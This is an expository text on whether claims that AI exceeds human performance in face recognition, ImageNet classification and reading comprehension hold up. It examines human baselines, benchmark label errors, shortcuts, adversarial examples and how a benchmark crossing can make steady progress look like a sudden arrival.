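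The first program to pass the human figure used a statistical method called Gaussian processes rather than a deep network. Lu and Tang (2014) describe it in *Surpassing Human-Level Face Verification Performance on LFW with GaussianFace*. The method bases its prediction for a new case on how similar that case is to training examples. Lu and Tang also drew on four other collections of photographs, from posed laboratory portraits to pictures from the web. One version of their program improved from 89.3% to 97.8% as they added these, and a combination of two versions reached 98.52%. Deep networks soon overtook the method, so this score was a poor guide to which approach would succeed.

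Lu and Tang cautioned that their method's passing the human level "may only be symbolically significant", because people are much better at recognizing familiar faces than strangers' faces and also use cues outside the face, such as the neck and shoulders.

FaceNet scored 99.63% in 2015, using one network and one threshold. That left the benchmark little room to measure further improvement. FaceNet rejected 13 pairs labelled as the same person, but it was right about five of them because the labels were wrong. Because of such errors, *The MegaFace Benchmark* (Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, Seitz and colleagues, 2015) put the highest possible score at 99.9%.

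| | Accuracy | Wrong pairs out of 6,000 (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFace, 2014 | 97.35% | 159 |
| People, cropped faces | 97.53% | 148 |
| GaussianFace, 2014 | 98.52% | 89 |
| FaceNet, 2015 | 99.63% | 22 |
| ArcFace, 2018 | 99.83% | 10 |

DeepFace and people differ by 11 pairs, which is within DeepFace's margin of error, but FaceNet's lead over people is far too large to be due to chance.

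### A million strangers

Labeled Faces in the Wild has only about 3,000 different-person pairs, so it cannot measure a false match rate of one in a million. Searching a large gallery requires rates that low. A false match rate of 1% would lower a benchmark score only slightly, but it would produce 10,000 false matches in a search of a million strangers.

Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues built MegaFace to test this. They collected a million Flickr photographs of more than 690,000 people to serve as distractors, meaning strangers in the gallery. In each trial they added one photograph of a known person to the distractors, searched with another photograph of that person, and counted a success if the added photograph ranked first.

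Finding the right photograph gets harder as the gallery grows, even if the program and the probes stay the same. Suppose only one stranger in 100,000 would be closer to the probe than the right photograph is. The right photograph will almost certainly rank first among ten distractors, but about ten strangers will rank ahead of it among a million. Programs that scored above 95% with ten distractors, which is roughly the difficulty of Labeled Faces in the Wild, fell to between 35% and 75% with a million.

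Tests with the large gallery also showed differences between programs that had seemed similar. On photographs of celebrities, FaceNet found the right person 70.5% of the time and FaceN 73.3%, although FaceNet had trained on more than 500 million photographs and FaceN on 18 million. On photographs of people taken throughout childhood and adult life, FaceNet scored 74.6%, FaceN 52.7%, and every other program less than 30%. The extra training data gave FaceNet no advantage on celebrities, but it may have helped a great deal in recognizing people at different ages.

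Some of the drop came from errors in the benchmark. Deng and colleagues checked MegaFace by hand and found many wrong labels. Their program, ArcFace, scored 81.0% on the original version and 98.4% on the corrected one. A competing method, CosFace, improved by almost the same amount, so the corrections didn't help only ArcFace. The 2015 programs were probably better than their scores too, but nobody can say by how much without rerunning them on the corrected labels.

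### The NIST evaluations

NIST runs the most demanding public tests of face recognition, and it withholds most of its images from developers so that they cannot train on them. NIST (2020) describes "massive gains in accuracy" between 2013 and 2018, when DeepFace, FaceNet and ArcFace appeared. By 2018, at least 30 developers had beaten the best algorithm of late 2013, so the gains were not limited to one company.

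In 2019, NIST reported that the most accurate algorithms could search good portrait photographs of 12 million people and rank the right person first in all but about one in a thousand searches. Most of the remaining failures came from ageing over many years, facial injuries and poor images. But for at least 5% of images, the right person often came first with a score too weak to distinguish a true match from a false one, so a human had to decide. Automated use therefore requires a minimum score as well as a good ranking. On that stricter measure, ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports a miss rate of 0.15% for the Japanese company NEC, with false alarms limited to at most one search in a thousand.

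NIST also tests verification, and in October 2026 its results table listed 451 developers. The figures below come from *FRTE 1:1 Verification* (2026), a summary by Neurotechnology, a company that takes part in the tests. Each row gives the share of same-person pairs that the program wrongly rejects at a fixed false match rate.

| Photographs compared | False match rate | Best false non-match rate | Median developer |
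|---|---|---|---|
| Two police mugshots | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Two mugshots at least 12 years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa photograph and border photograph | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, with the head turned at least 45 degrees further in one | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Two border photographs | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photograph and unattended kiosk photograph | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

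Twelve years of ageing makes almost no difference to the best programs, and a turned head makes only a little. Kiosk photographs are still difficult because no operator supervises the camera, many people look down, and the image may cut off part of the face or include another person's. The best program rejects a genuine kiosk photograph about 24 times as often as a genuine border photograph checked against a visa, even though the kiosk test permits ten times as many false matches.

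The best scores have also improved only slightly since March 2023. The leading false non-match rate fell from 0.16% to 0.14% for visa and border photographs, and from 0.21% to 0.20% for mugshots. None of these tests has a human baseline, so they measure how reliable the programs are but not their lead over people.

### People and algorithms on the same pairs

Phillips and colleagues tested people and algorithms on the same photographs, choosing pairs that had proved hard for people and for earlier algorithms. The newest of the four algorithms, from 2017, beat the median forensic examiner. A freely available network from 2015 did only as well as the median student, and one from 2016 was level with fingerprint examiners. Another 2017 network scored 0.85, between the medians for super-recognizers (0.83) and for facial reviewers (0.87), who are professionals trained to make faster and less rigorous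 comparisons than forensic examiners. Algorithms had passed the human figure on Labeled Faces in the Wild in 2014, so it took them three more years to beat more skilled people on harder pairs.

The most accurate results came from combining people with algorithms. Each person had rated every pair from −3 (certainly different people) to +3 (certainly the same). Phillips and colleagues converted the algorithm's scores to the same range and averaged the two ratings. When they combined one forensic examiner with the best algorithm, the median score was 1.0, which means that in at least half of these combinations every same-person pair got a higher rating than every different-person pair. Two examiners together had a lower median. Without an algorithm, it took four examiners or three super-recognizers to reach 1.0.

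Averaging helps when the partners make their mistakes on different pairs. If an examiner rates a same-person pair −1, leaning slightly towards "different", and the algorithm rates it +2.5, the average is +0.75, which is correct. Adding a second 2017 network to the best one brought no improvement, perhaps because the two tended to fail on the same pairs. The partner must also be accurate enough, and adding the 2015 network to an examiner didn't help. A super-recognizer's rating will usually pull an average further than an examiner's, whether it is right or wrong. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that super-recognizers' ratings clustered near the confident ends of the scale, while examiners used the whole range.

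In practice, the software usually searches a gallery and returns a list of candidates, and a person decides whether any of them is right. The two judgments are seldom averaged. Towler and colleagues gave people a test modelled on how passport officers do this job. Students got 46% right, forensic examiners 69% and super-recognizers 76%. On a difficult test with simple pairs, the same three groups had scored 82%, 90% and 97%. The list is harder at least partly because the software has already filled it with the strangers who look most like the probe. The gain that Phillips and colleagues measured shows that people and algorithms have complementary information, but an agency may not get that gain by simply having a person review the software's list.

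### What the finished system contains

After training ArcFace, Deng and colleagues discard the centres and keep only the embedding network. It takes a face crop of 112 by 112 pixels and returns 512 numbers in about 15 milliseconds. The rest of the matcher is a distance formula and a threshold. Any names are stored alongside the embeddings in an ordinary database, which the network cannot access.

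The triplet loss shows why training produces little beyond the ability to match faces. The loss depends on two distances and a margin. The labels only determine which photographs show the same person, so replacing each person's name with a unique number would not change the loss. The data don't record people's jobs, what they wanted when the picture was taken, or what they did next. Two networks that produce the same distances have the same loss, so also representing such facts would not lower it.

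Training pushes the network to ignore some of the information in a face, such as its expression. An expression is one of the best clues in a face to what someone feels or is about to do, but it changes from one photograph to the next. If the embedding gave much weight to expression, a smiling Anna would be far from an angry Anna, which would raise d(anchor, same) and therefore the loss. Lasting traits, such as the shape of the nose or signs of a person's sex, help to tell people apart, so an embedding may well contain them, but only as visual differences, with no information about what they mean in a person's life.

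A model can learn about subjects that aren't part of its training objective if knowing about them helps to reduce its error. Language models are trained only to predict the next word, yet they learn a good deal about chess and medicine, because text covers nearly every subject and knowledge of nearly any subject helps to predict it. To match faces, a network needs to learn how light, viewing angle, expression and age change the appearance of a face. The scores show that networks do learn this, but once every triplet satisfies the margin, the loss is zero and there is nothing more to learn from those photographs.

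The loss isn't specific to faces. Schroff and colleagues note that others had already used a similar one to rank images by visual and semantic similarity.

Relying on a face matcher's output can lead to wrongful arrests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States, as of March 2026, that followed a face recognition error. In one case, police held Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant. Surveillance footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant, a fact that anyone watching could have used but that a program comparing face crops could not.

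## What does a better-than-human score show?

In 2014, programs began to pass the human score on Labeled Faces in the Wild, which comes from *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification* (Kumar, Berg and colleagues, 2009). Kumar and colleagues' program was right on 85.29% of the benchmark's pairs of photographs, but nobody had published how well people did. So they showed all 6,000 pairs to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Ten workers rated how confident they were that each pair showed the same person, and Kumar and colleagues averaged the ratings. They ran the test three times, with different parts of the photographs visible.

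| What the workers saw | Accuracy | Wrong pairs out of 6,000 (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole photograph | 99.20% | 48 |
| The face only | 97.53% | 148 |
| Everything except the face | 94.27% | 344 |

With the faces blacked out, the workers were still right about 94% of the time. They could use hair, the type of event and the background, which was sometimes the same in both photographs. Kumar and colleagues concluded that programs should ignore these regions, since using them could raise benchmark scores without helping elsewhere. The workers' score on cropped photographs is therefore a fair comparison for a program that receives only a crop. GaussianFace, with about 89 wrong pairs, beat that score but not the workers' score on whole photographs. FaceNet, with about 22 wrong pairs, beat both.

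Averaging ten ratings probably raised the human score above a typical worker's. Some workers may also have recognized the faces, because the benchmark consists of photos of public figures. But the workers had no training and no special talent for the task. The 97.53% is the score for the averaged ratings of ordinary people, and a single ordinary person or a forensic examiner could well have scored differently.

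### One annotator on ImageNet

The human score for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is based on even less evidence. In its annual competition, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. They got five guesses per photograph, and an answer counted as an error if none of the five matched the one official label.

Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, had two people attempt the same task. Each annotator chose five labels from a list of all 1,000 categories, with 13 example photographs beside each name. The first practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images and had an error of 5.1%. GoogLeNet, the network that won in 2014, had an error of 6.8% on the same images. The second annotator practised on only 100 images, labelled 258 and had an error of 12.0%, about twice GoogLeNet's. Nearly half of this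 annotator's errors came from not noticing that the right category was on the list.

The first figure became known as the human error rate. A year later, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, combined six networks and reached an error rate of 4.94% on the full set of 100,000 test images. They reported that this was the first time a program had surpassed people on the benchmark.

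The two error rates differ by 0.16 percentage points, and the human sample was too small to detect a difference of that size. The annotator made about 76 errors in 1,500 images, which gives a standard error of √(0.051 × 0.949 / 1,500), or about 0.57 points, so the annotator's long-run error rate could easily have been anywhere from 4% to 6.2%. ResNet, which reached 3.57% later in 2015, did clearly beat this annotator. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) credits ResNet with passing human performance and still gives the error of "a trained human" as about 5%.

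People and programs also failed on different images. Of the first annotator's errors, 37% involved fine distinctions, such as those among the more than 120 breeds of dog in the test, compared with only 7% of GoogLeNet's. Small or thin objects were involved in 21% of GoogLeNet's errors and none of the annotator's. Kaiming He and colleagues' system made no errors in 113 categories but got 49% of letter openers wrong. They cautioned that their result did not show that machines were better than people at recognizing objects in general, because machines still failed on everyday objects that people recognized easily.

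In *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition*, Karlsson objects that the field was still using the first annotator, Andrej Karpathy, as its human baseline a decade later. He cites a later study with five people, which accepted more than one correct label per image and separated objects from living things. The median person scored 99% and the best program 95%. Five people is still a small sample, but the study removed much of the advantage programs got from knowing the names of dog breeds.

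### New photographs of familiar things

Both benchmarks test programs on photographs much like those in their training data. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it is later given. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested the effect of a very small shift. They built a second ImageNet test set by repeating the original procedure. They searched the same photo-sharing site for pictures from the same period and had Mechanical Turk workers check them. Every network they tested lost at least 11 percentage points of accuracy on the new set.

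Recht and colleagues found that the networks ranked in largely the same order on the new test as on the old one, and that a gain on the old test usually came with a larger gain on the new one. This counts against Karlsson's conclusion that the networks are good only at recognizing the particular images in ImageNet. If years of competition had merely tuned the networks to the old test images, the highest scorers should have lost the most on the new test. Recht and colleagues also made an easier version of the new test, using only photographs that most of the workers had matched to the label. With five guesses allowed, the ten best networks lost only 0.5 to 0.8 points on it, and none moved by more than one place.

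The networks therefore seem to have had trouble with slightly harder photographs, not just with new ones. Wrong labels may also explain some of the drop in accuracy. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the new set of 10,000 images has at least 436 more wrong labels than ImageNet's own error rate would produce.

A stable ranking supports the claim that one network is better than another, but gives less support to the claim that a network is better than people. A loss of 11 points is much larger than the lead that He and colleagues reported, so the network would keep that lead only if people also found the new photographs much harder.

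ObjectNet, which Andrei Barbu and colleagues published in 2019, tested a larger shift. They had people photograph household objects at home from odd angles, with the objects in unusual positions and unexpected rooms. Programs scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on earlier benchmarks.

Newer models handle many such changes better. *LAION-C* (2025) reports that the older tests have become less challenging for models trained on very large collections of web images. Volkov and colleagues compared ordinary photographs with drawings, toys and other imitations of the same categories. EffNetV2, a network trained in the traditional way on labelled images, scored 9.8 percentage points lower on the imitations than on single-label images overall, while the general-purpose model GPT-5.4 scored 2.3 points lower. EffNetV2 was still slightly more accurate on the imitations, at 79.0% to 75.6%.

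The ranking of systems on a perception task can change when the type of image changes. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) introduces PureDocBench, a test of converting page images into text, tables and formulas. It has 1,475 pages, each as a clean image, a digitally damaged image, and a real capture such as a phone photograph of a printout. Across 58 models, the average score was 11.6 points lower on real captures than on clean pages. TeleOCR, a specialist system, came first on clean pages with 87.2 out of 100 but scored 69.1 on real captures. The general-purpose Gemini 3.6 Flash rose from sixth place on clean pages to first on real captures, with 75.7.

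### Shortcuts

The workers in Kumar and colleagues' study were using a shortcut when they matched people whose faces they couldn't see. A shortcut is a cue that gives right answers on a benchmark but isn't the property the test was meant to measure. Training encourages shortcuts because it reinforces any cue that lowers the error. Robert Geirhos and colleagues collected many cases in a 2020 review, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. In one blatant case, which Melanie Mitchell describes in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, a program that had learned to detect skin cancer relied partly on whether the photograph contained a ruler, because photographs of harmless growths included one less often.

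Geirhos and colleagues had shown in 2019 how strong such a preference can be. They made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, chose it 22% of the time. They then trained the same type of network on versions of the ImageNet photographs repainted in random artistic styles, so that texture no longer predicted the label. This network chose the shape 81% of the time. The network could learn to use shape, but its usual training data had not required it to.

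Programs still rely heavily on an object's surroundings to recognize it. Volkov and colleagues cropped ImageNet's photographs tightly around each labelled object. EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's labels, fell from 91.4% on whole images to 58.0% on the crops. Gemma 4, a general-purpose model, fell from 75.4% to 59.7%, so EVA-02's 16-point lead disappeared. Shortcuts don't account for the whole drop, because some of the objects were tiny, and people also use surroundings to identify small things. Still, a ranking based on whole photographs is poor evidence of which program is better at recognizing the object alone.

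### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered on purpose to make a program fail, usually in a way that would not mislead a person. The simplest method is training in reverse. An attacker who knows the weights leaves them alone and changes each pixel in the direction that raises the error:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∂E/∂x),

where x is the image, E the error and ε the size of the change to each pixel.

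Small changes to each pixel have a large effect because there are so many pixels. Suppose a program computes a weighted sum of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit, and the weights have an average size of 0.05. If every pixel changes by 0.25 in the worst direction, the sum changes by 784 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 9.8. That can take the output of a logistic function from below 1% to above 99%.

In 2014, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy altered MNIST images of handwritten digits to fool a neural network, changing each pixel by at most 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network normally misread about 1% of digits. It misread 89.4% of the altered ones, with an average confidence of 97.6%, although people could still read them easily.

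Such attacks still work on some current models. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) tested programs that locate objects against adversarial patches, which are patterns an attacker can place in a scene. The attacks succeeded 57.7% of the time against InternVL3-2B, a small image-and-text model. The success rate fell to 35.4% on a set of Waymo images that were not used to design the patches.

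The model failed less often on the Waymo images than on the first set, but its failures were harder to detect. On the first set, nearly all the failures were omissions, where the model did not report the object, and other software can notice that. On the Waymo images, omissions accounted for only 4.6 points of the 35.4% failure rate. In the other failures, the model reported the wrong place or the wrong object, which later software cannot detect. These hidden failures rose from about 1% of cases to about 31%.

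### When benchmarks wear out

As scores rise, mistakes in the benchmark's labels matter more. OmniDocBench is a set of 1,355 document pages on which the best systems score above 90%, often within a point or two of one another. In May 2026, the PureDocBench paper reported 2,580 confirmed errors among the 21,353 pieces of text, tables and formulas that count towards the score in OmniDocBench version 1.5, or 12.1%.

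Errors on this scale can put the wrong system first. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, 12 of them with wrong labels. System A reads every item correctly and scores 88. System B misreads three of the correctly labelled items but matches five of the wrong labels, so it scores 85 + 5 = 90. This could happen if B's training data contained the same kinds of mistake, or the benchmark pages themselves, which had been public for over a year. The arithmetic is less simple for OmniDocBench, which gives partial credit for near matches, but a one-point lead there means little. *WeVisDoc* (2026) points out that the audit doesn't cover the later version 1.6.

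ImageNet has a similar problem. Volkov and colleagues relabelled its 50,000 validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. Another 33.3% of images, partly overlapping with these, showed things from more than one category, and 3.8% showed nothing from any category. With the new labels, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, but EVA-02's stayed at about 91.3%. The new scoring accepts any valid label, which makes the test easier for every model, so EVA-02's unchanged score suggests that it had learned to predict some of the original labelling errors. On single-category images where the new label contradicts the old one, GPT-5.4 scored 46% and EVA-02 36%. Where the labels agree, EVA-02 scored 97% and GPT-5.4 81%, so EVA-02 is still the better ImageNet classifier.

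### Performance and competence

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) uses a distinction from linguistics to explain why scores can mislead. Competence is what a person, animal or machine knows, and performance is what it does in a particular situation. An English speaker who says "swimmed" by accident still knows the past tense of "swim". Babies stare longer at an object that floats without support, which suggests that they know something about gravity and drop their toys only because they have poor control of their hands.

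A high score can hide a lack of competence, as when a program diagnoses cancer partly from the rulers in the images. Firestone is more interested in the opposite mistake of concluding that a machine lacks an ability because it failed strangely on a test that put it at a disadvantage. He recommends testing humans and machines under more equal conditions and checking whether the difference in their performance shrinks.

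Researchers can give machines some human limits before comparing them with people. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues designed adversarial pictures to fool networks that received images through a model of the human retina. To make these networks call a cat a dog, the alterations had to look somewhat doglike, and people who saw the pictures briefly also tended to answer "dog". Adversarial pictures usually fool machines more than people partly because the human eye cannot pick up the faint patterns that many attacks use.

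People can also be tested under a machine's limits. Some networks confidently label meaningless patterns as "crossword puzzle" or "bagel", which is less absurd given that they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, the participants agreed with the network more often than chance would predict.

Other differences remain after these checks. Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. All nine performed at or near chance, although the same kinds of network easily learned to judge whether two shapes were touching. Human limits could not explain the result, because people did better and had the same two possible answers as the networks. Firestone takes this as evidence of a real gap in what those networks could learn.

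Firestone's approach could be abused, because a defender of a machine can nearly always blame some difference in conditions. His answer is to test each excuse as a hypothesis, as Elsayed and colleagues did. The distinction between performance and competence also matters less to someone deciding whether to use a program. If an altered road sign makes a car fail to stop, it doesn't help that a person with the same kind of camera might have failed too. Competence matters more when a score is supposed to be evidence of general intelligence.

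The same scrutiny should apply to human scores. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Cameron Buckner argues that critics often compare machines with an inflated idea of human ability. The workers who matched hidden faces show that people take shortcuts too. But the ImageNet comparison was unfair to people in some ways. The annotator could look at 13 examples of each category, while the networks trained on about 1,200. The annotator made 18 errors because they didn't know a category was on the list, which is a failure of memory rather than vision. Without those 18, the annotator's error rate would have been about 3.9%, lower than the 4.94% of the network that supposedly surpassed people. Whether machines passed people in early 2015 therefore depends on whether memorising 1,000 category names is part of the task.

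Sometimes neither humans nor models could have done well on a test item. PureDocBench reports that 83 of its real captures were too hard to read for anyone to check the transcription reliably. Removing them raised the average score by 2.3 points and barely changed the ranking.

### Stating the claim

A claim of superhuman performance can be checked only if it specifies the task, the people, the conditions and the data. The two best-known claims are written out in full below.

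| | Faces, 2015 | ImageNet, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide whether two photographs show the same person | Include the official label among five guesses, from 1,000 categories |
| People | Ten untrained online workers per pair, with their ratings averaged | One annotator who had practised on 500 images |
| Conditions | Workers saw only the face | Annotator saw 13 examples per category and took about a minute per image |
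| Data | 6,000 pairs of news photographs of public figures | 1,500 web photographs for the annotator, 100,000 for the networks |
| Result | FaceNet 99.63% right, people 97.53% | Six combined networks 4.94% wrong, annotator 5.1% |

The face claim holds up well in this form, because the difference is large and both sides judged the same pairs. The ImageNet result is closer to a tie with one person. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) argue in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* that accurate claims about algorithms require measuring people just as rigorously. In practice, that means testing more people and deciding in advance which people are the relevant comparison. A border agency, for example, would want to compare a face matcher with its own officers, not with online workers.

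The task should also be described narrowly. In *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (2025), leading models scored 92% to 100% at comparing the sizes of objects, while people scored 93%. When the same models had to combine several views of a scene, they scored at most 70%, while people scored over 90%. Some of the models were superhuman at comparing sizes, but it would be wrong to call any of them superhuman at spatial perception.

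## Why can gradual progress look like arrival?

In early 2015, six combined networks beat one annotator on ImageNet by 0.16 percentage points, and this became known as the moment when machines overtook people at recognizing objects. Scores had already been improving for years. On a graph of scores over time, a human baseline is a horizontal line. The scores approach it in steps but cross it only once, and that crossing is when people can report that machines have passed humans, however small the last step was. Even the AI Index (2019), which plots ImageNet scores over several years, singles out the first method to surpass human performance.

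### ImageNet, year by year

The table gives the winning error, with five guesses per image, in each annual contest, counting only programs trained on the contest's own images.

| Year | Winning error | Fall in percentage points | Share of the previous winner's error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | | |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 2.4 | 9% |
| 2012 | 16.42% | 9.4 | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.74% | 4.7 | 29% |
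| 2014 | 6.66% | 5.1 | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 3.1 | 46% |
| 2016 | 2.99% | 0.6 | 16% |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 0.7 | 25% |

ResNet, from *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, won in 2015, and a small group of networks from *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017) won two years later. The organisers changed some of the categories before the 2011 and 2012 contests, so the first two steps are less exact than the rest.

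The winning error rate fell below the annotator's 5.1% between 2014 and 2015. In percentage points, that drop was smaller than any of the three before it. It removed the largest share of the remaining error, but only slightly more than the 2014 drop had.

The first published result below the human error rate of 5.1% came between contests, and the improvement was smaller still. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported an error of 4.94%, down from the previous best of 5.98% by the Chinese company Baidu. That is about 1,040 more correct answers on 100,000 images. The paper's best single network had an error of 5.71% on the validation images, so getting below the human rate seems to have required combining several networks. Compared with the same team's entry in the 2014 contest, the error fell in 824 of the 1,000 categories, stayed the same in 127 and rose in 49. This looks like many modest improvements,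 with no sign of a new ability appearing at 5.1%.

A smooth curve would have crossed the line at about the same time. If the error is multiplied by the same factor r each year, starting from E₀, it reaches a human error rate h after

t = ln(E₀ / h) / ln(1 / r) years.

From 2010 to 2017 the winning error fell by an average of 30% a year, so r is about 0.70. Starting from 28.2%, the formula gives 4.7 years to reach 5.1%, which falls between the 2014 and 2015 contests. The curve was fitted after the results were known, but it shows that steady progress can produce a crossing without any special event. The date also depends heavily on whose score is used as the human baseline. The second ImageNet annotator, who had practised less, had an error of 12.0%. With that baseline, the formula puts the crossing about 2.4 years earlier, and the 2013 winner did beat 12.0%.

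### From beginner to expert

The research group AI Impacts has measured how long machines take to go from beginner to expert human performance. For its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five untrained people tried the ImageNet task, and their median accuracy was 81%. Programs first beat that score in 2012 and passed the trained annotator three years later.

AI Impacts also estimates that programs took at least 14 years to reach the beginner's level, counting from LeNet-5 in 1998. That starting point is rough, because LeNet-5 read digits and ImageNet did not exist until 2009. Still, the estimate helps explain why progress can seem sudden. Someone who compared machines only with people would have noticed little for more than a decade, then seen programs go from worse than a beginner to better than a practised annotator within a few years.

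The range takes much longer to cross on some other tasks. According to timelines from AI Impacts (2020), programs took over 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman at draughts, and about 20 to go from beginner to high professional level at the video game StarCraft. *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017), an essay about how wide the human range is, gives the further example of self-driving cars, which seemed at the time to have stalled somewhere between the worst human drivers and the best. A machine reported to have reached "human level" could therefore be decades away from beating an expert, or only a few years away.

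### Where progress did jump

Some technologies do improve suddenly, so it is worth checking whether AI has. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) describes AI Impacts' search for jumps in nearly 40 technological trends. The researchers measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equaled, and found ten events that clearly equaled more than a century.

Nuclear weapons are the most extreme case. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT.

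The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was a different kind of jump. It was about four times as fast as the fastest passenger liners, but the speed and range of aircraft had been improving for years. Those improvements didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until an aircraft could fly the whole way. Gradual progress can therefore cause a real jump in what people can do. Face matching may have had similar thresholds. An automatic border gate would be hard to justify if it let through one impostor in a hundred, but might not be if it let through one in a million, so steady gains in accuracy could lead to gates spreading suddenly.

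Large, clear jumps occurred in 32% of the trends. Grace treats this as an upper bound at best, because the researchers had picked many trends that people suspected were discontinuous. In a separate count, *A prior for technological discontinuities* found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies, and it estimates that about four of these, or 8% of the 50, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test.

AI Impacts examined two AI trends and found no large jump in either. Progress in computer chess was so smooth that a result only four years ahead of the trend, in 2008, stands out. In the ImageNet contest, the 2012 winner, a deep convolutional network called AlexNet, beat the trend. The winning error rate had fallen by 2.4 percentage points in 2011, and another fall of that size would have brought it to 23.4%. AlexNet's was 16.4%, seven points lower, which amounts to about three extra years of progress. AI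 Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives four years using the logarithm of the error rate and six using its reciprocal. Only two earlier contests define the trend, so nobody can say which figure is best.

Grace also noticed that jumps often coincide with a lasting change in the rate of progress. The rate changed sharply in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one change came with a jump. Grace made this observation quickly and thought somebody should check it, but ImageNet fits it. The winning error rate fell by 9% in 2011, by 36% in 2012, and by at least 29% in each of the next three years. If the series has a turning point, it is 2012, when the best program still made about three times as many errors as the trained annotator. Passing the human error rate was not a turning point, and progress slowed soon after the winners did so.

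### The perceptron in 1958

People have also announced the arrival of human-like machines when there was no human score to beat. Frank Rosenblatt (1958) introduced the perceptron in his laboratory's magazine as a machine that "senses, recognizes, remembers, and responds like the human mind."

Rosenblatt supported his claims for the perceptron with calculations and computer simulations, mostly about telling squares from circles. In one example, the theory predicted that a perceptron with 100 units for each answer, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles, would be right 92% of the time on shapes it had trained on and 85% of the time on new ones. Guessing would score 50%. The simulations agreed with the theory's main predictions. Rosenblatt concluded that a perceptron could in principle read handwriting and respond to spoken commands, and he thought automatic translation might be the next stage.

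Rosenblatt's boldest claim was that a perceptron would form its own concepts without human training. The version he had simulated couldn't do this, and when left alone it ended up giving the same answer to every input. He based the claim on a new theorem about a modified design that he had only begun to simulate. Near the end of the article, he warned against expecting practical applications soon and listed human faces among the harder problems that researchers still had to study.

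The New York Times reported the news under the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". The computer scientist Kilian Weinberger says in Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* (2026) that people took it to mean "You can build a brain." Both the public and the machine's inventor had exaggerated what it could do. Film from the mid-1960s shows a researcher training the machine to distinguish men from women. It classified George Harrison of the Beatles as a woman because of his long hair.

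### Face matching in 2014

By 2014, researchers were comparing face-matching programs with a human score and putting the comparison in their papers' titles. The DeepFace paper's title includes the phrase "Closing the Gap to Human-Level Performance", and the GaussianFace paper's title includes "Surpassing Human-Level Face Verification Performance". The two programs' scores are only 1.17 points apart, but the human score lies between them. Readers who saw only the GaussianFace title would have missed Lu and Tang's caution, inside the paper, that surpassing the human score might be only symbolic.

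*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* opens by listing traffic signs, faces and handwritten digits as tasks on which convolutional networks already matched or beat people. It then presents ImageNet as a "more generic and challenging" task. The list is accurate, and it shows that one method worked on several kinds of image. But a reader could easily take it to describe a single machine gaining one human ability after another, when each result came from a different network.

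### Reading comprehension in 2018

In January 2018, programs from Microsoft and the Chinese company Alibaba passed the human score on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark of more than 100,000 questions about short passages from Wikipedia. According to Valley News, Microsoft's program scored 82.6 and people, who were paid online workers, scored 82.3. Researchers had tested dozens of programs since August 2016, when the first one fell short. Both companies called the result a historic milestone, and Alibaba's Luo Si said that machines could now answer questions such as "what causes rain" with high accuracy.

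Several experts objected that the benchmark did not test reading in the ordinary sense. Every passage contained the answer, so a program could often find it by matching words in the question to words near the answer. When researchers added nonsense that a person would ignore, the programs often gave wrong answers. Stephen Merity, who worked on language AI at Salesforce, called the result an "amazing achievement" but said it was "madness" to call it superhuman. He pointed out that the programs could not indicate when a passage lacked the answer. Pranav Rajpurkar, who helped design SQuAD, agreed that machines were still far from really reading.

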